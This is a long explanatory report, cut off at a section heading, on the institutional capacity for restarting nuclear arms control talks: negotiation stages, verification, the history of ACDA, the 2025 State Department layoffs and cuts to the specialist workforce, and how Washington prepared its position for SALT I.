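# Institutional capacity for arms control negotiation and the rapid resumption of talks

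## What it takes to restart arms control talks

Arms control is restraint that rival states agree on, or practise reciprocally, in their weapons or military activities. In their classic 1961 account, Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin described it as a supplement to a country's own military strategy, involving "some kind of collaboration with the countries that are potential enemies". *The Past and Future of Bilateral Nuclear Arms Control* (Woolf, 2023) explains that its primary aim is stability between enemies who keep their weapons, rather than disarmament. Arms control does not require a treaty. Schelling and Halperin also counted informal agreements, tacit understandings and self-restraint, and in 1991 Washington and Moscow pledged to eliminate thousands of shorter-range nuclear systems without negotiating.

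Most limits on nuclear forces have come out of talks, but talks stop, sometimes for a decade. When leaders decide to resume them, their governments may lack the staff, proposals and technical means to negotiate. People disagree about how much that preparation matters compared with the leaders' willingness to make a deal.

### The stages of a negotiation

Before a negotiation can begin, both sides must make a political decision to talk. For the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), this took more than two years. The United States proposed talks in December 1966, but the Soviet Union equivocated until May 1968, according to the reference article *SALT Treaties*. Talks did not open that year. On 20 January 1969, the day Richard Nixon became president, the Soviet Foreign Ministry repeated that it was willing to talk, and Nixon agreed.

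Each government then has to work out its delegation's instructions. Nixon ordered a long review of the strategic, political and verification questions, according to *SALT 1* by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). *SALT I, 1969–1972*, a documentary history from the State Department's Office of the Historian, dates these preparations from 27 January to 12 November 1969. After the delegation leaves, officials at home continue to revise its instructions and answer its questions, work that practitioners call backstopping. A US Air Force study from Air University describes one interagency team at the negotiating site and another in Washington that sends it ideas and assesses every party's proposals. During the first round of SALT, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, even had to clear his statements with Washington, according to Tal's *SALT begins*.

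Exploratory sessions come next. The two delegations met in Helsinki from 17 November to 22 December 1969 to settle procedure and an agenda and to learn what the other side had in mind. They found they disagreed widely about which weapons were "strategic", according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*.

Drafting the SALT I agreements took most of the next two and a half years, in sessions of several months that alternated between Helsinki and Vienna. Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed them on 26 May 1972. Drafters have to agree on definitions and on counting rules, which set how many units each weapon counts as. Rose Gottemoeller, later the chief US negotiator of New START, gives the example of the SS-18, a heavy Soviet missile. Under the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), every SS-18 counted as ten warheads, because negotiators used the largest number a side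 had tested on the missile (Gottemoeller, in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations*).

A signed treaty still needs ratification. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate must consent. In Russia, a majority of the lower house and then of the upper house must approve it, according to Bunn. This is a real hurdle, and both SALT II, signed in 1979, and START II, signed in 1993, never entered into force. A president can instead make a non-binding political commitment, which may not require Senate action, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

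Implementation follows, through data exchanges, notifications, inspections, and meetings of a joint commission that handles complaints. New START, the 2010 treaty that replaced START, was a fast case but still took 22 months from the agreement to negotiate to entry into force. Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev agreed to negotiate in April 2009 and signed the treaty on 8 April 2010. The Senate consented that December and the treaty took effect on 5 February 2011, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*.

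### Monitoring and verification

Monitoring means collecting information about what another party is doing. Verification is monitoring plus a judgement on whether that party is keeping the agreement. The Congressional Research Service calls this judgement essentially political, since the information almost always leaves some doubt and leaders have to decide whether an ambiguous activity matters. Washington has accepted less than certainty, calling a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it expected to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond.

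National technical means are the satellites, radars and other remote sensors that a state uses without the other side's help. Governments would run them even without a treaty, because they also supply ordinary intelligence. The negotiators who made them the basis of treaty verification never defined them. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, pointed out in 1985 that the treaties defined far more trivial terms in meticulous detail, and that neither side had pressed for a definition of this one.

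On-site inspections, in which one party's inspectors visit the other's facilities under agreed rules, take place only where an agreement provides for them. US treaties with Moscow have included them since the 1980s.

### Stops and starts, 1958 to 2026

The periods below cover nuclear weapons talks between Washington and Moscow. Most of the dates come from Woolf, Gottemoeller, the Congressional Research Service and Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*.

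| Years | Talks | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–63 | On | Test ban delegations met through years of deadlock, then concluded a limited ban in August 1963 |
| 1963–69 | Off for strategic arms | Washington proposed limits in 1966; Moscow hesitated, then accepted in 1968 |
| 1969–79 | On | SALT I and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, SALT II in 1979 |
| 1979–81 | Off | Soviet troops entered Afghanistan; Jimmy Carter withdrew SALT II from the Senate |
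| 1981–83 | On | Separate talks on intermediate-range and strategic missiles |
| 1983–85 | Off | Moscow broke off the talks |
| 1985–91 | On | Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987, START in 1991 |
| 1992–2002 | On and off | START II in 1993, a START III outline in 1997 that led to no treaty, the short Moscow Treaty in 2002 |
| 2003–09 | Mostly off | The two sides differed over what should follow START |
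| 2009–10 | On | New START |
| 2011–20 | Off | Occasional short meetings |
| 2020–22 | On, twice, for a few months | Two sets of working groups, no agreement |
| 2022–26 | Off | Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023; the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 |

Sokov, a senior fellow at the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, estimates that the two governments were negotiating for all but about five years between 1969 and 1991, but for only about five years between 1992 and 2025. He counts only talks in which delegations meet daily for weeks or months, so he excludes the high-level dialogue of the 2010s, which consisted of one- or two-day meetings about twice a year. Woolf treats such dialogues as an essential part of arms control because officials used them to discuss arsenals and plans frankly. Both can be right, since two days of exchanging statements may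 help officials maintain contacts but is not enough to draft a treaty.

Specialists call a long gap between agreements without serious negotiation an interregnum, and the present one has not ended. On 19 November 2026, the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement set out no steps toward limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). The next day, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026) reported that deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov believed the preconditions for official disarmament talks, whether with Washington alone or also with Beijing, were still missing. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that all three leaders would still have to put their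 diplomats and experts to work on actual proposals.

### Will and capacity

Political will here means that the leaders on both sides want to bargain and would give something up for a deal. Mike Albertson, who helped negotiate New START for the United States, says that each side has to want the same thing at the same moment (Albertson (2026), in *What Does the Future of Arms Control Hold?*). An opening is a period when both do. Standing capacity is what a government keeps when no talks are under way: people, an agreed position, verification tools, and contacts with the other side. The lack of each one causes a different kind of delay.

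Albertson estimates that a real negotiating team needs about a hundred lawyers, diplomats, intelligence analysts and verification equipment specialists from different agencies. If these people are not already in place, departments need weeks or months to find them before the first session. Drafting also takes longer, because the technical staff write the treaty text and find ways round problems. Both New START delegations included former START inspectors, who helped adapt the old verification rules to the new treaty. Most of the people who learned this work between the 1970s and the 1990s have since retired. Albertson expects that enough people will want to lead the next delegation, but that there will be too few to staff it.

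Without an agreed position, a delegation may have nothing to propose. In Washington, the State and Defense Departments, the Joint Staff and the intelligence agencies all have a stake in that position, as did a separate Arms Control and Disarmament Agency until the 1990s. A Brookings oral history (2016) describes how the National Security Council came to broker among them. In 1969, almost ten months passed between Nixon's inauguration and the first session in Helsinki. Time reported that autumn that the administration had predicted talks for August but had then heard mostly hints and half-promises from Moscow, so roughly seven of those months probably went to American preparation and three to Soviet delay.

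When a verification tool is missing, negotiators must either wait for it or leave the weapon out, and they have usually left it out. Gottemoeller explains that the strategic treaties limited missiles and launchers because satellites can see them and count them as they are destroyed. The treaties did not limit warheads in storage, partly because neither government has been willing to let foreign inspectors into its sensitive warhead facilities. Inspection agencies also take time to set up. The United States created its On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988 to carry out a treaty it had signed the year before, according to the U.S. Code's *§ 2595. Findings*. The Nixon administration started earlier on SALT, setting up a Verification Panel in July 1969, four months before the talks, to judge what it could monitor. The panel went on to meet nearly fifty times, according to the Office of the Historian.

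When contacts have lapsed, negotiators spend the early sessions finding out what the other side means. In June 1967 American leaders told the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that the two countries should limit their missile defences, because a good enough defence on one side would undermine the other's ability to retaliate. Gottemoeller writes that the Soviet leaders were baffled. Five years later they signed a treaty based on that idea. Sokov recalls a smaller version of the problem from the START talks, where more than once a proposal failed simply because the side making it had not understood the other's concern, and longer discussion produced wording that both could accept. Washington and Beijing have much less to build on. Their last formal meeting on nuclear arms control was in November 2023.

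### Whether capacity matters

Institutional capacity may not matter if governments lack the will to negotiate. Albertson's *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn't* (2026) quotes Paul Warnke, a former senior US arms control negotiator, who wrote in 1986 that a real problem in the field was that "neither side needs a deal". Without political will, a government could keep a hundred trained negotiators for twenty years with no benefit.

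Woolf's history supports this objection. The two powers, she finds, accepted treaty limits on their forces only after reconsidering what they needed. They limited missile defences in 1972 after recognising that the systems were expensive and did not work well. The ceiling in the 2002 Moscow Treaty equalled the number of warheads Washington had chosen for itself the year before. On this reading, negotiators write down what governments have already decided, and a better delegation would only do so sooner. Recent experience also supports the objection. The Arms Control Association's *Restoring Russian-U.S. Arms Control* recounts that Russia refused a US offer in 2023 to discuss arms control "without preconditions". Even Albertson, who worries about staffing, puts much of the blame on the absence of constructive partners in Moscow and Beijing. His summary of a 2022 workshop at Lawrence Livermore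 National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, reports a widespread belief that the gap in arms control would last exactly as long as Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping stayed in power (Albertson (2022), in *Facing the Coming Arms Control Interregnum*). The same summary advises the United States and its allies to enter the gap with concrete proposals ready, which makes sense only if a chance for talks might arise.

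The objection is harder to sustain because political will is not always fixed. Between 1967 and 1972, Soviet leaders who had at first seen no sense in limiting missile defences came to want a limit. American explanations and the cost of the defences may have helped persuade them.

The two views can be tested only in periods when governments were willing to talk, since capacity makes no visible difference while a government refuses. If capacity matters, prepared governments should have finished sooner than unprepared ones, and some chances to negotiate should have passed while a government was still getting ready. If only will matters, determined leaders should have managed about as well with improvised teams. The test ban shows how hard the cases are to interpret. John F. Kennedy announced new talks in June 1963 and had a treaty by August. Sokov credits delegations that had kept meeting when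 there was no prospect of progress. But the Cuban missile crisis had badly frightened both leaders the previous autumn, and the treaty they signed was narrower than the comprehensive ban Kennedy had announced.

Will and capacity tend to rise together because a government that wants a deal hires people to get one. Cases in which the capacity existed for some other reason are therefore more informative. The START inspectors, for example, were employed to carry out an old treaty and turned out to be useful for a new one. Inferring a lack of will from a failure would be circular, so evidence of will has to come from what leaders offered before anyone knew the result. The sample is also small, with eight binding agreements limiting nuclear forces between 1972 and 2010.

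Timing may be the most useful evidence. The working groups that Sokov thought promising met in December 2021 and January 2022, and the invasion of Ukraine ended them in February. If openings last months, and negotiating teams and inspection methods take years to build, a government that waits for an opening to start building them will usually be too late.

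## The people who negotiate and the offices that employ them

Albertson would put about a hundred people on a full negotiating team. They come from about half a dozen professions. Diplomats run the sessions, get to know their counterparts and work out which demands the other side might drop. Lawyers draft the text and keep track of what earlier treaties meant. Scientists and engineers judge whether a proposed limit would constrain a weapon and whether anyone could check it. Military officers know which restrictions would interfere with their own forces, and intelligence analysts estimate what the other side has and how much of it satellites would detect. Interpreters translate what each side says and help the lawyers compare the two language versions of a treaty, which normally have equal legal force.

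Governments employ plenty of physicists and Russian speakers, but few of these specialists have taken part in arms control talks. People gain that experience by serving as junior members of a delegation, supporting one from their capital, working as inspectors, or sitting on the commissions that handle complaints under a treaty. In US-Russian nuclear arms control, none of these jobs has existed since New START expired.

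Suitable people were scarce even while New START was in force. In 2011 the State Department brought a retired diplomat, John Ordway, back to head the American side of the treaty's commission. Kennedy, in *Getting State Back into Nuclear Arms Control and Nonproliferation*, attributes his success there to a combination of diplomatic skill and deep knowledge of Russia and its language. When diplomats like him leave for good, their contacts are lost too. Bonnie Jenkins, the under secretary of state for arms control in the Biden administration, writes in The Steady State's *Consensus Lost* that negotiators build consensus outside the formal meetings, through personal relationships that take decades to form. The Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure of Arms Control* (2026) says the United States has lost the trained people, routines and professional relationships that a government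 needs before negotiations start.

### The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, 1961–1999

For almost four decades the United States kept many of its arms control specialists in a small organisation, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA). Dwight Eisenhower had earlier tried having a disarmament adviser, Harold Stassen, in the White House, but Stassen clashed with the secretary of state. John F. Kennedy signed the law creating ACDA in September 1961. According to Graham (2008), in *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process*, its sponsor told the Senate in effect that the subject was too important to be "buried in the State Department". The department's main job is to maintain good relations with other countries, and arms control often means annoying them, for instance by pressing Pakistan about its nuclear programme or accusing Russia of breaking a treaty. Graham thinks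 the department usually puts good relations first.

The law required ACDA to supply the scientific, military, economic and other information needed for a realistic policy, and to prepare and manage American participation in negotiations. It also allowed the agency to run inspection systems. ACDA never did so, and Goodby and Koplow (2021), in *An ambitious arms control agenda requires a new organization*, think such a large and expensive task would have overwhelmed it. The director was the principal adviser on arms control to both the secretary of state and the president, but in practice access to them depended on whether they and the national security adviser trusted the director.

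ACDA had only about 200 staff, working in the State Department's building. Goodby and Koplow believe the small size helped, because ideas reached the director quickly and the staff had no other business. Diplomats and military officers came on loan. Chemists, biologists and physicists came from universities for renewable two-year stints, under a law that lets federal agencies borrow such people. This gave ACDA current scientific expertise without requiring academics to become career officials. Permanent staff preserved knowledge of past negotiations. The general counsel's office, for example, kept an exhaustive record of them, which the agency's last director doubts anyone could now reconstruct (Holum, in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*).

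The agency's clearest achievement is the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them. The State Department opposed the idea at first because it wanted a shared nuclear force with NATO allies. ACDA argued for the treaty almost alone within the government, then led the American side in the Geneva negotiations. Graham thinks the treaty might never have existed without an independent agency. If he is right, ACDA's staff helped to change what the government wanted, rather than only speeding up a negotiation that leaders already supported.

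ACDA's other successes are harder to attribute to the agency. Its director, Gerard Smith, led the SALT I delegation, but the White House controlled him closely. Graham also credits the agency with the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1995 decision to make the NPT permanent and the 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty. He was its general counsel for many years, and Holum was its director, so neither is neutral. But the government inspectors who reviewed the successor bureaus in 2004, and wanted to merge two of them, also wrote that ACDA had "achieved enormous success".

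The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) mattered less in the 1980s. Lind (1989), in *The State Department and Arms Control*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called ACDA's technical expertise formidable but found that the State Department usually overshadowed the agency. State Department officials chaired the interagency groups for both the INF and START talks, while ACDA mostly provided technical support. The INF Treaty therefore shows that Washington could negotiate a major agreement without a powerful independent agency, but not that it could have done so without ACDA's experts.

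ACDA had enemies throughout its existence. Graham used to joke that it was, per head, the most controversial government agency in history. After Senator Henry Jackson attacked the SALT I agreements, the Nixon White House cut ACDA's budget by 30% in 1973 and reduced it to what a spokesman called "a research and staffing agency". A new director, Fred Iklé, rebuilt it a few years later, which Graham believes was possible because the agency's legal structure had survived. Later presidents sometimes filled its senior posts with people who disliked arms control. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (December 1992) described a decade of decline and poor morale at the agency, during which arms control expertise had spread widely across the rest of the government.

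ACDA closed on 1 April 1999, partly because of a bargain over the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it had helped to negotiate. The Clinton administration wanted the Senate to approve the convention by early 1997, so that the United States could join as an original party and help shape the inspection rules. Jesse Helms, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, could hold up the vote, and he wanted ACDA and two other independent agencies merged into the State Department. In December 1996 the White House told Holum that ACDA would have to lose its independence. By early 1997 all four of its assistant directors had left, and Helms was unlikely to confirm replacements.

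### Inside the State Department

The department has since reorganized the same work several times. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) traces most of the changes.

| Year | Change |
|---|---|
| 1999 | ACDA closes. The State Department sets up an arms control bureau and a nonproliferation bureau |
| 2000 | Verification staff get their own bureau, at the insistence of Congress |
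| 2005–06 | The department merges the arms control and nonproliferation bureaus |
| 2010 | The verification bureau takes over arms control, along with several offices from the merged bureau |
| 2025 | The department merges arms control and nonproliferation again |

Holum's team had tried to preserve the director's access to the president. Under the merger deal, a new under secretary could attend every National Security Council meeting on arms control and send the president a memorandum through the secretary of state, who had to forward it but could add comments. State Department negotiators were shocked that a subordinate could openly disagree with the secretary. Holum made the case to Secretary Madeleine Albright on the drive to a White House meeting, where the two argued opposite sides of an issue. On the way back, she told him it had worked well and accepted the plan.

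The arrangement worked as intended for about twenty months, until the Clinton administration ended. John Bolton, the next under secretary, openly disdained formal arms control treaties and relied on a few officials who shared his priorities. In 2004, inspectors found three bureaus, with about 350 staff in total, fighting over responsibilities and sometimes sending the department's leaders competing memos. The nonproliferation bureau had too much work, while the arms control bureau was "largely in search of work" and some of its staff were embarrassed by how little they had to do. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *The Bureau of Arms Control* (2004) recommended merging the two bureaus.

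Holum called these "self-inflicted wounds", since the officials in charge had not wanted the arms control bureau to do its job. Whether or not he was right, the inspectors had run into a basic difficulty with keeping negotiators on staff. Negotiators look idle between talks, and a manager who wants to use staff efficiently will move them elsewhere. Less than five years after the inspection, the United States needed them for New START.

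New START is evidence against the view that ACDA's merger into the State Department did great harm. The department negotiated the treaty in about a year, without ACDA and after the 2005 reshuffle. Gottemoeller led the delegation while heading the verification bureau. Holum himself counted the treaty among the Obama administration's major achievements. However, the delegation could still draw on people who had learned the work under earlier treaties. A 2013 Harvard study that Holum cites found that the department was struggling to recruit and keep technical experts, so the damage may not yet have been visible in 2010.

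### The 2025 layoffs and who is left

Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced the latest reorganisation in April 2025. In May the department planned to lay off 141 people in the bureaus under the arms control under secretary, and expected another 104 to leave voluntarily. Defense One's *New plans detail State Department layoffs and changes* reports that this would cut the group by about 22%, which implies that it had roughly 1,100 staff before the cuts, about three times as many as the bureaus inspectors visited in 2004. The group also handles arms sales and other security work, so the planned cut among arms control specialists could have been well above or below 22%.

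The actual layoffs came on 11 July 2025. Across all its offices, the department dismissed more than 1,100 civil servants and nearly 250 members of the Foreign Service, the career diplomatic corps. These figures come from Mark Goodman, a State Department scientist who had retired that February, in The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025). They do not reveal how many of these people worked on arms control, but several accounts identify the offices and jobs that went:

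- the entire Multilateral Nuclear Affairs team, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump, Laureates Agree* (2025);
- an office in the nonproliferation bureau that led work on nuclear threats from Iran and North Korea, according to Goodman;
- a senior adviser on chemical and biological weapons who managed programmes worth more than $50 million, and who described the dismissal in The Foreign Service Journal (2025);
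- several senior intelligence analysts working on Russia and Ukraine, according to the Kyiv Independent's *US State Department fires Russia and Ukraine analysts in recent layoffs*, which cites The New York Times.

Most of the arms control jobs on this list concerned multilateral treaties or the spread of weapons to other countries, so the layoffs may have done less harm to a future negotiation with Moscow than to American diplomacy at the United Nations. But in September 2025 eight members of Congress wrote to Rubio about reports that experts on nuclear testing and verification had gone as well. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. John Garamendi, they asked which remaining officials had any experience negotiating with Russia or China.

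The department has since filled its top arms control posts. Thomas DiNanno, who was still awaiting Senate confirmation in late July 2025, is now the under secretary, and Christopher Yeaw was running the merged bureau by February 2026, when he spoke at the Hudson Institute (2026). But some lower posts were still vacant. After the NPT review conference failed in 2026, Jenkins wrote that the United States had still not appointed an ambassador for the treaty or for the Conference on Disarmament, the permanent negotiating forum in Geneva. Many of the nuclear experts who had worked for her had left.

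The wider diplomatic service has shrunk too. The Senior Foreign Service, whose members hold ranks equivalent to generals, fell from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. In *The State of the U.S. Foreign Service* (2026), a survey by the American Foreign Service Association, the diplomats' union, 65% of respondents said that policy changes since January 2025 had harmed relationships with foreign counterparts. Negotiating teams need such relationships. The 65% figure may be too high if people with grievances were more likely to answer.

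A bill in Congress would let Foreign Service officers who were pushed out return without retaking the entrance test (Newhouse, 2026, *A year after State layoffs, ex-feds say US is paying the price*). But about four in five of those laid off in July 2025 were civil servants, as are many of the technical specialists.

American law does little to prevent such losses. When Congress abolished ACDA, it transferred the duty to hold expertise to the secretary of state. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the secretary "must have the capacity" to provide the information that arms control policy requires, but the law leaves most of the staffing and structure to the department. At the House Foreign Affairs Committee's March 2025 hearing, *Arms Control, International Security, and U.S. Assistance to Europe* (2025), the subcommittee chairman noted that Congress had written into law only one assistant secretary's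 position in the two arms control and nonproliferation bureaus.

### A new agency or a bigger department

Goodby and Koplow want to return to a separate organisation, called the Cooperative Threat Reduction Agency. Besides traditional treaties, it would cover cyber weapons, artificial intelligence and joint projects such as the destruction of old Soviet weapons. It might also take over some work from the Defense Department office that sends inspectors to Russia, and from the Energy Department agency that maintains American warheads. They argue that one senior official should work only on these issues, and that only a dedicated agency would give specialists a career. They admit that absorbing inspections would sacrifice the small size that made ACDA quick. As a first step, they suggested that Joe Biden appoint a special assistant in the White House and leave the legislation for later, but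 Biden did not create the agency.

ACDA's history gives this proposal some support. On the NPT, the independent agency won an argument that it would probably have lost inside the State Department. Paul Bracken, a Yale professor who advised the Pentagon, told senators in 2021 that there was no longer an "arms control lobby inside the U.S. Government", according to the journalist Walter Pincus. But independence did not protect ACDA from hostile presidents. Nixon cut it within a year of signing its biggest agreements with Moscow, and Congress stopped defending it in the 1990s. A new agency would face the same politics.

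Holum prefers a compromise, an independent agency that has protected funding but uses a larger department's administrative services. He doubts that a White House adviser alone would be enough, because an adviser cannot direct a department's staff or budget.

The State Department, however, defends merging its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. DiNanno told the Senate in March 2026 that the two had often been "at odds with each other" and that the merged bureau worked better. As evidence, DiNanno (2026), in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, listed civil nuclear agreements with other countries, more than 100 diplomatic protests to stop missile-related shipments, and a doubling of visa denials to protect sensitive technology. These results concern nonproliferation and export control, not limits on another country's arsenal, so they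 are weak evidence that the merger has helped the United States prepare to negotiate such limits. DiNanno also reported progress in talks with other nuclear states about future arms control, but gave few details.

Two former Biden administration officials make a better case for consolidation. Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, point out that both old bureaus had offices for biological weapons and for multilateral nuclear affairs, which was hard to explain to foreigners. They expected an under secretary who also controlled aid for counterterrorism and policing to have more influence in the department. They also thought that the real obstacle to arms control was Moscow and Beijing's lack of interest, and that one assistant secretary could do the work of two. Kimball disagreed with the last point because the under secretary would have five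 bureaus to run instead of three, and fewer senior people to help. DiNanno's portfolio now includes Mexican drug cartels and undersea cables, and a budget of $9.1 billion, most of it foreign assistance.

Schwartz and Wier supported the merger on the condition that the department fund and staff the work properly. They worried about layoffs and noted that the under secretary's own office was already the smallest of its kind, with the next smallest almost 50% larger. The department carried out the merger, but it also began the layoffs about three weeks after they wrote.

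An older complaint is that arms control officials care more about reaching agreements than about security. Opponents said this of ACDA, but Lind's 1989 paper for Heritage directed the charge at the State Department and proposed moving some of the department's arms control staff to ACDA. His main example was a large Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which the whole US government agreed violated the ABM Treaty. The Pentagon wanted to declare a material breach, serious enough to release the United States from the treaty, while the State Department wanted to keep pressing Moscow to comply. Later in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. Persuasion had worked, though the United States had also refused to conclude START while the radar stood.

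Lind and the defenders of ACDA wanted different policies, but they agreed that the State Department tends to put good relations with other countries first. Holum cites the nuclear cooperation deal with India, negotiated between 2005 and 2007. The department's own nonproliferation experts objected that it would reward a country that had stayed outside the NPT, and they lost. He concedes that the deal would almost certainly have gone through anyway, but thinks a stronger advocate for nonproliferation might have won better terms. Senator Richard Lugar had a similar worry about verification. In 2010 he opposed putting it in the same bureau as arms control, because an official who wants to close a deal has a reason to overlook its weak points.

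### Specialists in a service of generalists

Negotiators need a reason to stay in the field. At the State Department, Foreign Service officers move to a new job every few years, often in another country, and promotion favours those with broad experience. Civil servants can stay in one subject for decades but have fewer routes to the top. Holum observed that diplomats who spent years mastering arms control often saw their careers stall while colleagues in traditional diplomacy moved up. The department tended to use its scientists to draft talking points and answer questions. He argued that an expert can learn to negotiate more easily than a generalist on a three-year posting can learn the details of arms control.

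Kennedy, a retired diplomat who served as ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, is more worried about losing the generalists. They bring languages, negotiating skill and knowledge of the other country, but by the end of 2020 the arms control bureau had virtually no career ladder for them. In 2004, the inspectors had found only two Foreign Service officers in the bureau's Washington posts. Diplomats filled the arms control jobs in Vienna and Geneva, so Kennedy proposed linking those jobs to posts in Washington, where officers could learn the subject before going abroad and apply it when they returned. She also suggested lending staff to Congress, the National Security Council, the Energy Department and universities.

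A more radical proposal in the Foreign Service Journal (2009) would have given civil servants most of the leadership posts below the political level and kept recruiting good people whether or not talks were under way, much as armies train officers in peacetime. This addresses the problem the 2004 inspectors found, but it requires a government to pay for people it may not use for ten years. The 2025 layoffs, by contrast, gave ambitious young diplomats another reason to avoid small specialist offices. According to Goodman, the department rewrote its rules so that Foreign Service officers in abolished offices could not compete for jobs elsewhere.

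Training programmes can help only with part of this, because participants still need a government job in which to use what they learn. The United Nations has run a disarmament fellowship for young diplomats since 1979, and the newer Arms Control Negotiation Academy teaches early- and mid-career professionals through simulated talks. Participants learn the procedures and meet people from other countries with whom they may later negotiate.

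Long experience may also be poorly suited to current negotiations. Yleem Poblete, who ran the verification bureau in the first Trump administration, told the House hearing in March 2025 that some of her former colleagues were "operating in a distant past" and paid too much attention to Europe. Kennedy was friendlier to the staff but saw a similar gap. The United States had developed a group of experts in both Russia and arms control during the Cold War, but it had no equivalent group for China.

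### Russia, China and the United Kingdom

Much less information is available about the staff of other countries' arms control offices, but Russia has clearly kept the same senior people for longer. Ryabkov has been a deputy foreign minister since 2008 and led the Russian side in the talks of 2020 and January 2022. At least five people have been confirmed to the American under secretary's post over the same period. Russian diplomats have also been able to specialise in arms control without holding back their careers. Anatoly Antonov, who negotiated New START opposite Gottemoeller, later became ambassador in Washington. Yet this continuity has not led to a new treaty since 2010.

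China's foreign ministry has had a separate arms control department since 1997, and its diplomats have taken part in multilateral negotiations such as those on the test ban. But China has never negotiated a treaty limiting the size of its own nuclear forces. The Obama administration invited Chinese officials to observe the New START talks, and they refused. Brad Roberts, a Pentagon official at the time, took the refusal to mean that Beijing did not want to get too close to the idea of verification, according to Pincus. A Chinese delegation would probably begin with less practical experience of verified nuclear limits than an American or Russian one.

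Britain has gone further than the United States in combining departments. In 2016 it set up the Counter-Proliferation and Arms Control Centre, with staff from the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence and other ministries. Diplomats and defence officials should find it easier to agree on a position because they already work together. Britain's task has also been easier because it has never had to negotiate limits on its own nuclear forces with Moscow.

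## Agreeing a position at home before talks begin

The departments that send a delegation rarely want the same thing. The armed forces own the weapons, the intelligence agencies would have to watch for cheating, and the diplomats want terms that the other side might accept. Governments usually settle these differences in steps. Military planners judge which weapons the country needs, officials write a paper setting out several possible agreements, the departments argue about it, and the leader decides. That decision becomes the delegation's written instructions, and backstopping starts once talks begin.

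### How Washington prepared for SALT I

The Johnson administration had a proposal almost ready in the summer of 1968, after two institutions had changed their minds. The CIA had refused to monitor arms control agreements because accusing Moscow of a violation might expose its sources. When its director agreed that the agency would monitor compliance, an agreement without inspectors became possible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the armed services, had thought an agreement could at best do no harm, but they advised that this one would improve American security. Officials were still working out the delegation's instructions when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. Morton Halperin, one of the three officials who worked on the proposal, gave this account at a roundtable of former officials, which the Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland published as *Arms Control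 Policy and the National Security Council* (2001).

Nixon's officials started again, and by mid-1969 they had five options. The first three did not restrict missile technology. The fourth added a ban on MIRVs, missiles with several warheads that can each hit a different target, and the fifth also restricted other improvements to missiles. According to the Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*, Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, called the options paper "a model of fairness", meaning that it gave no clear basis for choosing.

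The State Department and ACDA preferred the fourth or fifth option. Gerard Smith argued that a narrow agreement would shift the arms race to whatever it left out, and that a broad one would make cheating easier to spot because any new missile would be a violation. The Joint Chiefs rejected both broad options and saw merit only in the second and third. Civilian officials in the Defense Department wanted to begin by probing Soviet intentions, perhaps with a proposal that the United States did not actually want. Kissinger asked what would happen if Moscow accepted such a proposal.

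This was a real danger. John McCloy, who had advised earlier presidents on disarmament, recalled at the same meeting that Washington had once pressed Moscow hard for elaborate inspections. When officials studied what they would allow on American territory, they found they were reluctant too, and only Soviet refusals had spared them embarrassment. In the 1980s the United States proposed surprise inspections of chemical plants anywhere, and about a year later Soviet negotiators began pushing for them too. Speakers at the Maryland roundtable said that Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who had thought of the idea, then opposed it.

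After the 1969 meeting, Kissinger sent Nixon the options and the main disagreements. The delegation received the president's decisions in seventeen formal memoranda over the course of SALT I, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to its SALT documents. Instructions could be strict, as in 1973, when the delegation was to hear any Soviet counterproposal in full but give no American opinion until new instructions arrived (Kissinger 1973, *Instructions for SALT, Geneva, September 24, 1973*).

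The way a government asks its departments for advice can affect the position it adopts. In 1968 the State Department asked the Pentagon about banning biological weapons. The Pentagon passed the question down to the army staff who ran the weapons programme, and they opposed any limit. Nobody above them wanted to challenge them, so the proposal went no further. In 1969 Nixon's staff instead asked for a list of options with the arguments for and against each. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who now had to defend his views in front of the president almost every week, said the military could do without the weapons, and Nixon gave them up. Halperin, who was then on Nixon's staff, thinks leaders will get what they want on the biggest issues under any system, and that a formal process matters more for issues below that level. The country also had a new president in 1969, so the change in process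 may not fully explain the different outcome.

### The Verification Panel and the Ungroup

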